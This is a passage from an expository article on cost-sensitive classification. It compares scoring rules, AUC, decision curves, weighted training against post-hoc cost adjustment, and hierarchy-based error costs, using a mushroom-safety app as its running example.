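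To see the link with costs, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. A false alarm then costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, and the threshold F/(F + M) is simply c. The app answers "poisonous" whenever q is at least c. Now let c take every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If the mushroom is poisonous, the app is wrong for every c above q, and the average cost is

∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2

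If it is edible, the app is wrong for every c up to q, and the average cost is

∫ from 0 to q of c dc = q²/2

Both are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average cost over all thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to work from 1966 and states it without the factor of 2, which does not change a ranking.

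Equal weights suit the mushroom app poorly. With a cost ratio between 100 and 10,000, c lies between 1/10,001 and 1/101, which is about 1% of the range. Half of the Brier score's weight falls on values of c at which a lost meal is worse than a poisoning. As a result, an error that matters a great deal may make little difference to the score. Giving a poisonous mushroom a 1% probability of being poisonous adds 0.980 to the total, and giving it a 0.01% probability adds 0.9998. With its threshold of 1/1,001, the app would label the mushroom "poisonous" in the first case and "edible" in the second.

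Cross-entropy is also an average cost, but with weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), which are largest near 0 and 1, where one error is far worse than the other. Cross-entropy gives the same two mushrooms losses of 4.6 and 9.2. Flores and colleagues therefore consider it more sensitive to rare decisions with serious consequences.

### Hand's objection to the area under the curve

Medical researchers often prefer the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. An ROC curve plots the share of poisonous mushrooms that an app catches against the share of edible ones that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen poisonous mushroom gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edible one. Researchers can calculate it without specifying error costs or choosing a threshold, which is a large part of its appeal.

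David Hand, a British statistician, showed in 2009 that AUC implicitly includes error costs. For a calibrated classifier, AUC equals 1 minus a multiple of the average cost, where the classifier's own scores determine how much weight each value of c gets. If one app gives most mushrooms probabilities near 40%, its AUC mainly reflects cases in which a false alarm is two-thirds as bad as a miss. If another app's probabilities cluster near 1%, its AUC mainly reflects cases in which a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The two AUCs therefore measure different things, even though the harm of a poisoning doesn't depend on which app someone uses.

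Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages the cost using the same weights for every classifier and scales the result so that 1 is perfect. His original default weights, from a beta distribution proportional to c(1 − c), peak where the two errors are equally bad. For the mushroom app, these weights are even worse than the Brier score's, since only about 0.03% of the weight falls on values of c below 1/101. Users can choose another beta distribution, but Flores and colleagues object that practitioners can't easily justify the numbers that define its spread.

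Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defended AUC by showing that it consistently measures an average cost if users set thresholds by the share of cases they want to flag. Flores and colleagues accept it for decisions with a quota. For example, a hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds has to rank its patients, and if nobody knows how many beds will be free, AUC averages over the possible numbers of beds. A forager has no quota, because calling one mushroom poisonous doesn't affect the answer for the next.

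### Decision curves and plausible ranges

Doctors faced the same problem of uncertain costs and developed their own graph. In decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006, the starting point is the risk t at which a patient would accept treatment. A woman who would take the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer at a 2% risk, but not at a lower one, is treating one missed cancer as equal to 49 unnecessary treatments. The net benefit of a test on N patients is

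(true positives)/N − (false positives)/N × t/(1 − t)

The analyst plots net benefit against the risk threshold t, over the range that patients and doctors consider reasonable, alongside lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. At each t, the test with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost.

Vickers was also among the authors of a 2017 paper, led by Melissa Assel, which argued that the Brier score can't measure clinical usefulness because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues agree with the complaint but propose a different remedy, which is to keep the average and restrict it to a plausible range from a to b. Any probability outside the range moves to the nearer end, an operation called clipping. With y equal to 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, the average cost over the range is

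[mean of (y − clip(q))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a))

again with a factor of 2 that they leave out. When they repeated the 2017 comparison with this score, its rankings closely followed those from net benefit at a 5% threshold.

They tested the idea on data from breast-cancer screening, where experts disagree about when to recommend tamoxifen and have proposed risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Of the four models they compared, a version of XGBoost adjusted for a 2% threshold had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But when they scored the models only on thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with a score about 18% lower than the rest. The ranking held when they moderately changed the ends of that range. This is a single dataset, but it shows that choosing a model by a general-purpose score can mean rejecting the one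 that best suits the actual decision.

Someone still has to choose the weights within the range, and the choice matters when the range is wide. For the mushroom app's range of 100 to 10,000, equal weights on c put half the total weight on ratios below about 200. Flores and colleagues also offer a clipped version of cross-entropy, which spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds and so puts half of it on ratios below about 1,000. Someone who gives a range of "somewhere between 100 and 10,000" probably means something closer to this second weighting.

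### Expected cost as the standard score

Few researchers use any of these scores. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to examine 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Of the papers that evaluated two-class classifiers, more than half at ICML (a general machine-learning conference) and at FAccT (a fairness conference) reported accuracy. At CHIL (a health conference), AUC was the most common metric. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or cross-entropy for evaluation, although cross-entropy is a standard training loss.

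Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, argues that expected cost should replace most of the usual scores for decisions. For each combination of true class and decision, her formula multiplies the cost by the frequency of the class and by the share of that class that received the decision, then adds up the results. Because the class frequencies are a separate term, a tester can use the frequencies found in the woods where people will use the mushroom app, even if the test set contains far more poisonous mushrooms. The set of decisions can also differ from the set of classes. For example, the decisions after a brain scan might be "operate", "send home" or "do more tests".

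Ferrer divides the result by the cost of the best program that ignores its input. Any value above 1 means users would do better without the classifier. At a cost ratio of 1,000, version A of the mushroom app scores 10,390/9,500, or 1.09, and version B scores 0.17. Ferrer prefers this score to net benefit, which has no fixed reference point of this kind.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, is a special case of expected cost, like ordinary accuracy, but it makes an error cost more the rarer the true class is. F1 is not a special case of expected cost, which Ferrer considers a fault. Suppose two apps each make 20 errors on 1,000 mushrooms, 100 of them poisonous. Under uniform costs they should tie, but F1 for the poisonous class is 0.89 if an app's errors are all misses and 0.91 if they are all false alarms, so F1 gives a higher score to the app that flags more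 mushrooms. Someone who thinks misses are worse can put that into the cost matrix directly. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) also recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against F1 and its relatives.

Calculating expected cost requires a cost matrix, which most people don't have. Ferrer suggests working out the costs with experts in the task, and she found that almost no field except speech processing did this routinely. Researchers who report accuracy are also choosing costs, because accuracy treats all errors as equally costly. That is a good reason not to treat accuracy as neutral, but it doesn't make any other matrix correct, as the SnakeCLEF organisers conceded about their own.

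Flores and colleagues propose a score that addresses this difficulty when people can agree on a range of cost ratios. Their interpretation assumes that users treat the classifier's scores as probabilities, and that a missed case does the same direct harm whatever the cost ratio. It covers only two classes, and they leave extending it to more for future work. An app that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms can use their score, but a contest with 1,784 species would still have to choose a cost matrix, or try several and check whether the winner changes.

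## Putting costs into training or into the decision

Someone who has chosen a cost matrix can use it at two stages. Weighted training and similar methods use the costs during training, so that the finished classifier already favours the less costly mistakes. Cost adjustment after training leaves the training loss unchanged and applies the costs when the program makes a decision. Both approaches would give the same answers if the network learned perfectly, but real networks give different answers, and adjusting afterwards often works better, as Autor, Caplin and colleagues found in *Misaligned by Design* (2025).

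### Changing what the classifier learns from

Weighted training multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight for its true class. With cross-entropy, the loss for an input x of class y becomes

−w_y ln p(y|x)

The mushroom app's makers might choose a weight of 1,000 for poisonous species and 1 for edible ones. Such weighting is common in medicine. According to *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022), the developers of CheXNeXt, an influential network for reading chest X-rays, made the loss for missing pneumonia about 100 times the loss for wrongly reporting it. They seem to have done this both because missing a case is harmful and because pneumonia was rare in the data.

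Resampling changes the training set instead. An engineer duplicates examples of the class whose errors cost more (oversampling) or deletes examples of the other class (undersampling). Elkan proved that if a learning method uses a threshold of 1/2 and the costs require a threshold of t, the engineer should multiply the number of examples in the class whose errors cost less by t/(1 − t). For the mushroom app, t is 1/1,001 and the factor is 1/1,000, so a collection of a million edible mushrooms shrinks to a thousand. This discards most of the information about edible mushrooms. Copying every poisonous example 1,000 times keeps that information but makes training much slower.

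MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999, changes the training labels. It trains several classifiers on random samples of the training data and averages their class probabilities for each training example. It then gives every example the label with the lowest expected cost and trains one final classifier on the new labels. With the mushroom app's costs, MetaCost would relabel an edible mushroom as "poisonous" if the first classifiers gave it a 1% chance of being poisonous.

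MetaCost works with any learning method and any cost matrix. According to *Metacost*, a page in Waikato's documentation for the Weka machine-learning toolkit, the results should resemble those of averaging many classifiers and then minimising expected cost, but the method produces a single fast classifier. If the costs change, the user has to relabel the data and train again. Jan, Wang and colleagues (2017) object in *Soft Methodology for Cost-and-error Sensitive Classification* that the relabelling depends on an overly ideal assumption, which makes the method hard to analyse.

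Class weights are less flexible than a cost matrix because they have one number per class instead of one for each pair of true and predicted classes. Under SnakeCLEF's costs, for example, calling a venomous snake harmless costs 5, and any other mistake involving a venomous species costs 2. One method of turning a matrix into weights, which Autor and colleagues attribute to Zhou and Liu, makes the ratio of two classes' weights equal to the ratio of the costs of mistaking each for the other. Venomous species then get a weight of 5/2 = 2.5 and harmless ones a weight of 1.

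Suppose a snake has a 40% chance of belonging to one harmless species and a 10% chance of belonging to each of six venomous ones. The weighted figures are 0.40 for the harmless species and 0.25 for each venomous one, so the program gives the harmless answer, at an expected cost of 0.6 × 5 = 3. Any venomous answer would have an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8. The expected-cost rule would choose a venomous species because it uses the whole cost matrix.

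### Adjusting the probabilities afterwards

Cost adjustment after training starts from the class probabilities of an ordinary network. The program multiplies each probability by the weight of its class and divides by the total, so that the results again add up to 1:

adjusted p(y|x) = w_y p(y|x) / Σ_k w_k p(k|x)

Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 5% chance of showing pneumonia, and missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Multiplying each probability by the relative harm of missing that outcome gives 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 for pneumonia and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 for no pneumonia. The adjusted figure for pneumonia is then 4.95/(4.95 + 0.95), or about 0.84, so the program reports pneumonia.

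The patient's chance of having pneumonia is still 5%. The 0.84 reflects the relative expected costs of the two possible answers, and it exceeds 1/2 exactly when the original probability exceeds the two-class threshold, here 1%. If the costs can't be expressed as class weights, as with the snakes, the program can apply the expected-cost rule to the original probabilities instead.

Weighted training aims at the same 0.84. Take a group of X-rays that the network can't tell apart, of which a share q show pneumonia. If the network outputs p for all of them, the average weighted loss is

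−99q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The expected weighted loss is lowest when 99q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which gives p = 99q/(99q + 1 − q). This is the same as the adjustment formula, so any difference between the two methods must come from how well the network learns.

If training has reached the optimum, the formula can also be reversed to recover ordinary probabilities, by dividing a weighted network's outputs by the weights and rescaling them. An engineer can also apply part of a class's weight in training and the rest afterwards. For example, training with a weight of 10 and then multiplying that class's output by 9.9 gives a total weight of 99.

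### Chest X-rays, cats and maple trees

Autor and colleagues tested both methods on medical images and everyday photographs. They took 91,324 chest X-rays from a public collection, each labelled with one disease or none, and trained a standard network on them for 40 passes through the training data. In separate experiments, they put a weight of 99 to 1 on pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), infiltration (a shadow in the lung tissue) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In another, they weighted every class by its rarity. For the photographs, they used CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and put the 99-to-1 weight on the hardest class in each, cats and maple trees respectively. They repeated every experiment five times.

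The table gives averages over the five runs. Weighted loss is what weighted training is meant to minimise, so lower is better. Classification utility credits each correct label with the weight of its class, so higher is better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
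| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All diseases, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Later adjustment, which ignores the weights until the end, had a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven experiments, even though weighted training minimises that loss directly. The loss was 7% lower for pneumonia and 27% lower for cats. In every experiment except the one on infiltration, the worst run of later adjustment beat the best run of weighted training.

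The gains in utility were much smaller. Utility was tied to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration, and for cardiomegaly the best weighted run was slightly ahead of the best adjusted one. This is partly expected, because a better probability changes a label only if it crosses a threshold.

The utility figures for pneumonia also depend on very few patients. About 0.3% of the X-rays showed pneumonia and a fifth of the images were used for testing, so the test set had roughly 55 pneumonia cases, each with a large weight. Repeating the training averages out its randomness but doesn't add patients. The team also scored each run at the epoch that gave the best result on the test images, which inflates both methods' scores.

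None of this is an argument for ignoring costs. On pneumonia, weighted training clearly beat ordinary training without any adjustment.

### Why weights might weaken learning

The team's explanation is that weights reduce the "incentive to learn", meaning the amount by which the loss falls when a network gets better at telling classes apart. Suppose half the X-rays in a group show pneumonia, and the network learns to split the group into two equal parts, with pneumonia in 90% of one and 10% of the other. Ordinary cross-entropy falls by 0.37. With weights of 1.98 for pneumonia and 0.02 for no pneumonia (a ratio of 99 to 1, with an average of 1), the loss falls by only 0.017. It was already low if the network gave every X-ray in the group a 99% score for pneumonia, so learning the split could reduce it only slightly.

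By contrast, splitting a group with only a 1% chance of pneumonia into equal parts with chances of 0.1% and 1.9% lowers the ordinary loss by 0.0050 and the weighted loss by 0.0057. Ordinary training therefore rewards splitting the 50% group about 74 times as much as splitting the 1% group, while weighted training rewards it only about three times as much.

These figures also show a gap in the explanation. At a cost ratio of 99, the program should report pneumonia whenever the chance is above 1%. Splitting the 50% group changes no decisions, but splitting the 1% group does, so weighted training seems to focus on the right cases. If it still does worse, the network may need the easy distinctions to learn the hard ones, perhaps by learning from clear cases what pneumonia looks like. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. Autor and colleagues note that weighted training gives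 stronger incentives at extreme probabilities and might be better where the early stages of learning are very easy.

Noise could be a simpler explanation. The training set contained roughly 190 pneumonia X-rays among about 64,000 images, and with a 99-to-1 weight those few images carry almost a quarter of the total weight, so oddities in a handful of them can affect the whole network. The team considered a related argument from statistics, that equal weights give the most precise estimates, and rejected it because weighted training had beaten ordinary training whose outputs weren't adjusted for the costs. But that comparison can't rule out noise, because, as the team points out elsewhere in the paper, unadjusted outputs score badly simply because they ignore the costs, however much the network has learned.

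The size of the effect may also depend on the number of classes. In their earlier study, Caplin and colleagues trained networks with only two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia, and put 70%, 90% or 99% of the weight on pneumonia cases. The networks' outputs became less informative when that weight was too high, but the later paper describes the differences as economically small.

### How the effect of weights fades

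In some deep networks, class weights in the training loss eventually stop affecting the predictions. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures a network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, this effect had disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed about a given picture, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting points.

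This happens because a large network can fit every training example. When p(y|x) is close to 1, the loss −w ln p(y|x) is close to 0 for any weight w. If the score for the right class leads by s, cross-entropy is roughly e^(−s), and a weight of 99 turns this into

99e^(−s) = e^(−(s − 4.6))

because ln 99 is about 4.6. The weight acts like a fixed handicap of 4.6 points. Training keeps increasing the scores, so the handicap matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal theory of the effect.

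Many engineers stop training long before this point. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, but people usually train the model for three or four. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserve part of the effect. A weight of 99 therefore has no fixed effect in a deep network, because the effect depends on when training stops and on settings unrelated to costs. Undersampling, which deletes examples, did have a lasting effect on the predictions, so Byrd and Lipton suggest it as a possible alternative when there is plenty of data.

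The pneumonia networks in *Misaligned by Design* reached their best results within ten epochs, and later adjustment did better at every epoch, so fading can't fully explain why weighted training did worse. Fading also doesn't automatically favour later adjustment, because later adjustment relies on the network's probabilities, which are often too close to 0 or 1 once the network has fitted every training example.

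### Older methods and business data

In 2001, Elkan expected resampling to make little difference to the standard methods of the time. In a Bayesian classifier, it changes only the assumed frequency of each class. In a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of tests, it has little effect on which tests the program chooses, although it can strongly affect which branches the program later removes. Elkan therefore recommended learning from the data as they are and then working out the decisions. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost matrix all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, so none of the three made the classifier better at telling the classes apart.

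Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, using nine datasets on fraud, direct marketing, lost customers and credit. The costs varied from case to case. For example, missing a fraud cost the amount of the transaction, while an investigation cost a fixed 10. The team trained logistic regression (a simple model that adds up weighted features), neural networks and gradient boosting (a sum of many small decision trees), using ordinary cross-entropy, weighted cross-entropy or the expected cost itself as the training loss.

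The table shows the average savings compared with the cheapest policy of giving every case the same answer. A perfect model would score 1.

| Training loss | Threshold | Logistic regression | Neural network | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary | Based on costs | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Weighted | 1/2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Weighted | Based on costs | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
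| Expected cost | Based on costs | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Ordinary training with a threshold of 1/2 misses most of the possible savings. Ordinary training with a threshold based on the costs gave the best results in the table for neural networks and gradient boosting. For neural networks, it beat weighted training with a threshold of 1/2 by only 0.41 to 0.40, a difference far too small to show that weighting does harm. Logistic regression did slightly better with the costs in the training loss than in the threshold.

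Combining weighted training with a cost-based threshold usually worked badly, because it counts the costs twice. With a ratio of 99, the weights inflate the odds of pneumonia by a factor of 99, and the 1% threshold then favours pneumonia by another factor of 99, so the program behaves as if a missed case were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm. Vanderschueren and colleagues recovered most of the savings by recalibrating the weighted models' outputs before applying the threshold.

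### When weighting should still help

The result for logistic regression fits older theory. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that if a model can represent the true probabilities, ordinary training followed by a cost-based threshold is optimal, given enough data. They also found that if the model is too simple to represent those probabilities, this method is no longer optimal, and the best version of the model depends on the cost ratio.

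Suppose a simple mushroom app estimates risk from cap width alone, using a formula in which risk can only rise or fall steadily with width. If both small and large mushrooms are riskier than medium ones, the formula will be wrong for some widths. Ordinary training optimizes the overall fit, which may be poor near the threshold of 1/1,001. Cost weights can shift the errors to widths where they do less harm. A large network needs this less because it can fit much more complicated patterns.

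Jan and colleagues tested soft cost-sensitive classification, which minimises a mixture of cost and error rate, on 22 benchmark datasets and two real-world ones. On most of them it led to lower costs than ordinary classification. But the ordinary classifiers ignored costs altogether, so the result doesn't show that the soft method would beat adjusting for costs after training. Jan and colleagues also warn that methods which minimise cost alone can become "paranoid" about big mistakes and overfit the training data. Earlier researchers had found that such methods even had higher costs on new data than ordinary classifiers on some easy tasks.

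Training on the cost of decisions has a better reputation in planning problems, such as choosing delivery routes from predicted travel times. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as effective, although many are slow because they solve the planning problem repeatedly during training. Travel-time forecasts are often single best guesses without probabilities, so a planner has less to adjust afterwards.

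For a modern image classifier, it makes sense to start with ordinary training and apply the costs later, when making decisions. Weighted training is worth trying if the model is very simple or doesn't output usable probabilities. An engineer who tries it should compare it, on the same test data, with an ordinary classifier whose decisions are adjusted for the costs. Weighting will almost always look good against an ordinary classifier with a threshold of 1/2.

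### Training once for many costs

Adjusting for costs after training also lets people with different costs share a classifier. A forager, a hospital and a biologist could all use the same mushroom network, each with their own cost matrix, whereas weighted training would require three networks. Cross-entropy is a natural loss for training a shared network because it averages over many cost ratios. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* derives a family of training losses, including cross-entropy, from probability distributions over unknown costs.

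Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that the shared probabilities are good enough for everyone. Suppose the app gives each mushroom in a large group a 2% chance of being poisonous, and 2% of them are. Half of the group have white gills, and 3.9% of those are poisonous, compared with 0.1% of the rest. For a user who thinks a poisoning is 100 times as bad as a lost meal, the app rejects the whole group. If a lost meal counts as 1, the average cost is 0.98 per mushroom. A simple rule that rejects only the mushrooms with white gills would cost about 0.53.

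In 2021 Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues defined a predictor that no such simple rule can beat. They called it an omnipredictor. Its definition starts with a set of losses, one for each possible user, and a set of rival rules. For each loss ℓ, the user turns the predicted probability p(x) into the decision d(p(x)) with the lowest expected loss. The predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the set and every rival rule c,

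average of ℓ(d(p(x)), y) ≤ average of ℓ(c(x), y) + ε

where ε is a small allowance for error. The same predictor has to satisfy this for all the losses, including those that nobody had in mind during training.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibration is enough for a broad family of losses. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups as well as overall. In the mushroom example, the groups would include the mushrooms each rival rule accepts and those it rejects. If the app gives a set of mushrooms a 2% chance of being poisonous, then 2% of those with white gills and 2% of the others must be poisonous. Gill colour then adds no information within the set, so the same decision is best for all its members, whatever the costs, and the white-gill rule can no longer do better than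 the app.

The guarantee covers only the rival rules in the chosen set, so a rule outside it could still do better. The training method must also be able to find any group in which the probabilities are wrong, which becomes harder as the set grows. The allowance ε can be too loose when costs are very unequal. On a scale where a poisoning costs 1, a lost meal costs 0.001. An ε of 0.01 then allows the average loss per mushroom to exceed the best rival's by the equivalent of ten meals, while an app that always answers "poisonous" loses at most one meal per mushroom.

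Decision calibration, which Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, makes a more modest promise. Users should be able to calculate their average cost correctly from the classifier's own probabilities. If δ is a rule that turns the probabilities into a decision, then

average of C(δ(p(x)), y) = average of Σ_k p(k|x) C(δ(p(x)), k)

must hold for every cost matrix C and every decision rule δ in a chosen family. If the app calls 10,000 mushrooms edible and gives them an average risk of 0.02%, about two should turn out to be poisonous. The expected-cost rule minimises the right-hand side, so it also minimises the true cost on the left, compared with the other rules in the family.

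Decision calibration doesn't protect a user against the white-gill rule, because it only compares rules that use the app's probabilities, and the app gave all those mushrooms the same 2%. But it remains practical with many classes, such as 1,000 species. The data needed to check every possible combination of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of species. Zhao and colleagues showed that if users choose among a limited number of decisions, such as "eat" and "leave", the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially. Their method of correcting a trained network's probabilities improved decisions on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet.

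Both guarantees hold on average over inputs from the same population as the data they are based on. An app trained on European data could satisfy either guarantee in Europe and still underestimate the risk of mushrooms in Japan.

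## Using a class hierarchy as a stand-in for costs

Setting a cost by hand for each of the 999,000 possible confusions between 1,000 classes is impractical, but a class hierarchy can supply the costs. The hierarchy is a tree with the classes at the bottom and increasingly broad groups above them, and the cost of an error depends on how far apart the two classes are in the tree. A common measure of this distance, used in the early ImageNet contests, is the height of the lowest group that contains both classes. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge*, Brust and Denzler (2018) counted 1,860 nodes (classes and groups together) in the part of WordNet that covers ImageNet's 1,000 contest classes. A short program can fill in the whole cost matrix from those nodes and the links between them.

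For example, the death cap and Caesar's mushroom belong to the genus Amanita, and the field mushroom and the yellow stainer belong to the genus Agaricus. In a tree with only species and genus levels, confusing two species of the same genus costs 1 and confusing species of different genera costs 2. Suppose the mushroom app gives a photograph the probabilities below. The last column is the expected cost of answering with each species.

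| Species | Genus | If eaten | Probability | Expected tree cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom | Agaricus | Edible | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Caesar's mushroom | Amanita | Edible | 0.32 | 1.06 |
| Death cap | Amanita | Deadly | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| Yellow stainer | Agaricus | Poisonous | 0.02 | 1.60 |

The field mushroom is the most probable species, but the two Amanitas together have a probability of 0.62. If the app answers "Caesar's mushroom", the cost is 1 if the mushroom is a death cap and 2 if it is an Agaricus, so the expected cost is 0.30 × 1 + 0.38 × 2 = 1.06. This is the lowest figure in the column, so the expected-cost rule picks Caesar's mushroom.

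### Putting the tree into the training loss

In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) revived interest in class hierarchies, which image researchers had mostly ignored for years. They noted that ImageNet classifiers now made far fewer errors, but that the severity of the remaining errors, as measured by the hierarchy, had hardly changed. They proposed two hierarchical losses, which penalize an error less when the true and predicted classes are close together in the hierarchy.

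Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the probability of a class into steps down the tree. The probability of a death cap, for example, is the probability of Amanita times the probability of a death cap given Amanita. If C_0 is the true class, C_1 the group above it, and so on up to the root C_h, the loss is

−Σ_l λ(C_l) ln p(C_l | C_{l+1}), with λ(C) = e^(−α × depth of C)

where l runs from 0 to h − 1 and depth is the number of steps below the root. If α is 0, all the weights are 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary cross-entropy. A larger α puts relatively more weight on the steps near the root.

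Suppose a photograph shows a death cap and the network gives that species a probability of 0.3. Ordinary cross-entropy is 1.2 however the network divides the remaining 0.7 among other species. With α = 0.5, the hierarchical loss gives the genus term a weight of 0.61 and the species term a weight of 0.37. If the 0.7 goes to Caesar's mushroom, which is in the same genus as the death cap, the loss is 0.37 × 1.2 = 0.44. If it goes to a mushroom in a different genus, such as an Agaricus, the loss is 0.61 × 1.2 = 0.73.

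The other method, soft labels, changes the target. In ordinary training the target is 100% for the true class. With soft labels, class A gets a share of the target when the truth is C:

y_A = e^(−β d(A,C)) / Σ_B e^(−β d(B,C))

Here d is the height of the lowest group containing both classes divided by the height of the tree, and the loss is −Σ_A y_A ln p(A). With β = 5, the target for a photograph of a death cap is about 91% death cap, 7.5% Caesar's mushroom and 0.6% for each Agaricus. With a very large β, the target is nearly the ordinary one, which puts all the weight on the correct class.

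Bertinetto's team tested both losses on 608 ImageNet classes and on iNaturalist'19, a collection of wildlife photographs covering 1,010 species. The table shows the results for iNaturalist. In the last column, a right answer counts as 0.

| Training loss | Top-1 error | Average height of a miss | Average height over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Hierarchical, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
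| Hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

The mild settings made misses slightly less severe without making them more frequent. The strong settings reduced the average height of a miss further, but they added so many misses that the average height over all images went up. On the ImageNet classes, the mild settings gave no clear gain in the average over all images, and the strong ones again made it worse. Bertinetto and colleagues describe this as a tension between accuracy and the severity of mistakes.

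### Applying the tree only at the decision

The average severity of a network's mistakes can fall just because it makes many extra mild ones. Suppose one classifier makes 100 errors of height 6, and a second makes the same 100 plus another 100 of height 1. The average height of an error falls from 6 to 3.5, although the second classifier is plainly worse. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* when they plotted the errors of networks trained with strong versions of the two losses. Severe errors were about as common as before, and the networks had mostly added mild ones.

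As an alternative, they adjusted for costs after training, taking the costs from the tree, as with the four mushrooms above. Measured over all images, this only marginally reduced the severity of errors in the top answer, and no other method they tested did significantly better than the ordinary network.

They also proved why the top answer so rarely changes. Suppose species i has a probability above 0.5, and the program could switch to species j, which meets i at height h in the tree. Switching adds h to the loss if the truth is i, saves at most h if the truth is another species below the meeting point, and makes no difference if the truth is any other species. The expected loss from switching is at least h × p(i), and the expected saving is at most h × (1 − p(i)), so the program should stay with i whatever the shape of the tree. Modern networks give their top class a probability above 0.5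 on a large share of images. The tree had much more effect on the order of the lower-ranked guesses, which matters when a person sees a list of five or twenty.

Leaving the training unchanged also keeps the probabilities better calibrated. On the 608 ImageNet classes, Karthik and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.6% for ordinary training and 59% for soft labels with β = 5. Rescaling the outputs afterwards reduced the 59% to 11%. A large gap is unsurprising given the formula for soft labels. A network that learned the mushroom targets perfectly would give even the clearest Caesar's mushroom a 7.5% chance of being a death cap. Since the app's threshold is 1/1,001, it would never call anything edible. Hierarchical cross-entropy produced much smaller gaps than soft labels, between about 1% and 6%.

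Researchers have since returned to changing the network, and they now measure the result more carefully. Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, showed that another popular score, the average tree distance of the top 20 guesses, does not depend on their order. On one dataset, the best possible ordering and its reverse both scored 2.06. They proposed a replacement that compares the order of the guesses with the order the tree implies, and reported that their own network scores best on it.

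The comparison in *H$^2$EDL* (2026) comes closest to answering the objection about extra mistakes, because its two networks have practically the same accuracy. When an ordinary network misidentified an aircraft, it still named the right manufacturer 38.9% of the time, compared with 46.2% for a network that multiplies probabilities down the tree. That is a real improvement in the kind of error, although more than half of both networks' errors still named the wrong manufacturer.

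Other work concerns models trained on both images and text. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) changes only the text descriptions that OpenAI's CLIP compares with each image. The new descriptions led to fewer severe mistakes than rival methods on four of five datasets. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports more answers that are right at every level of the tree, but its method assumes a complete and balanced tree, which few real classifications have. Open-source language models that can read images also have difficulty with hierarchies, which *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) attributes to the language model inside them.

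### Answering at a coarser level

A tree also gives a classifier more answers to choose from. An app that can't identify the species of an Amanita can still answer "a mushroom of the genus Amanita". The probability of a group is the sum of its members' probabilities, which is 0.62 here.

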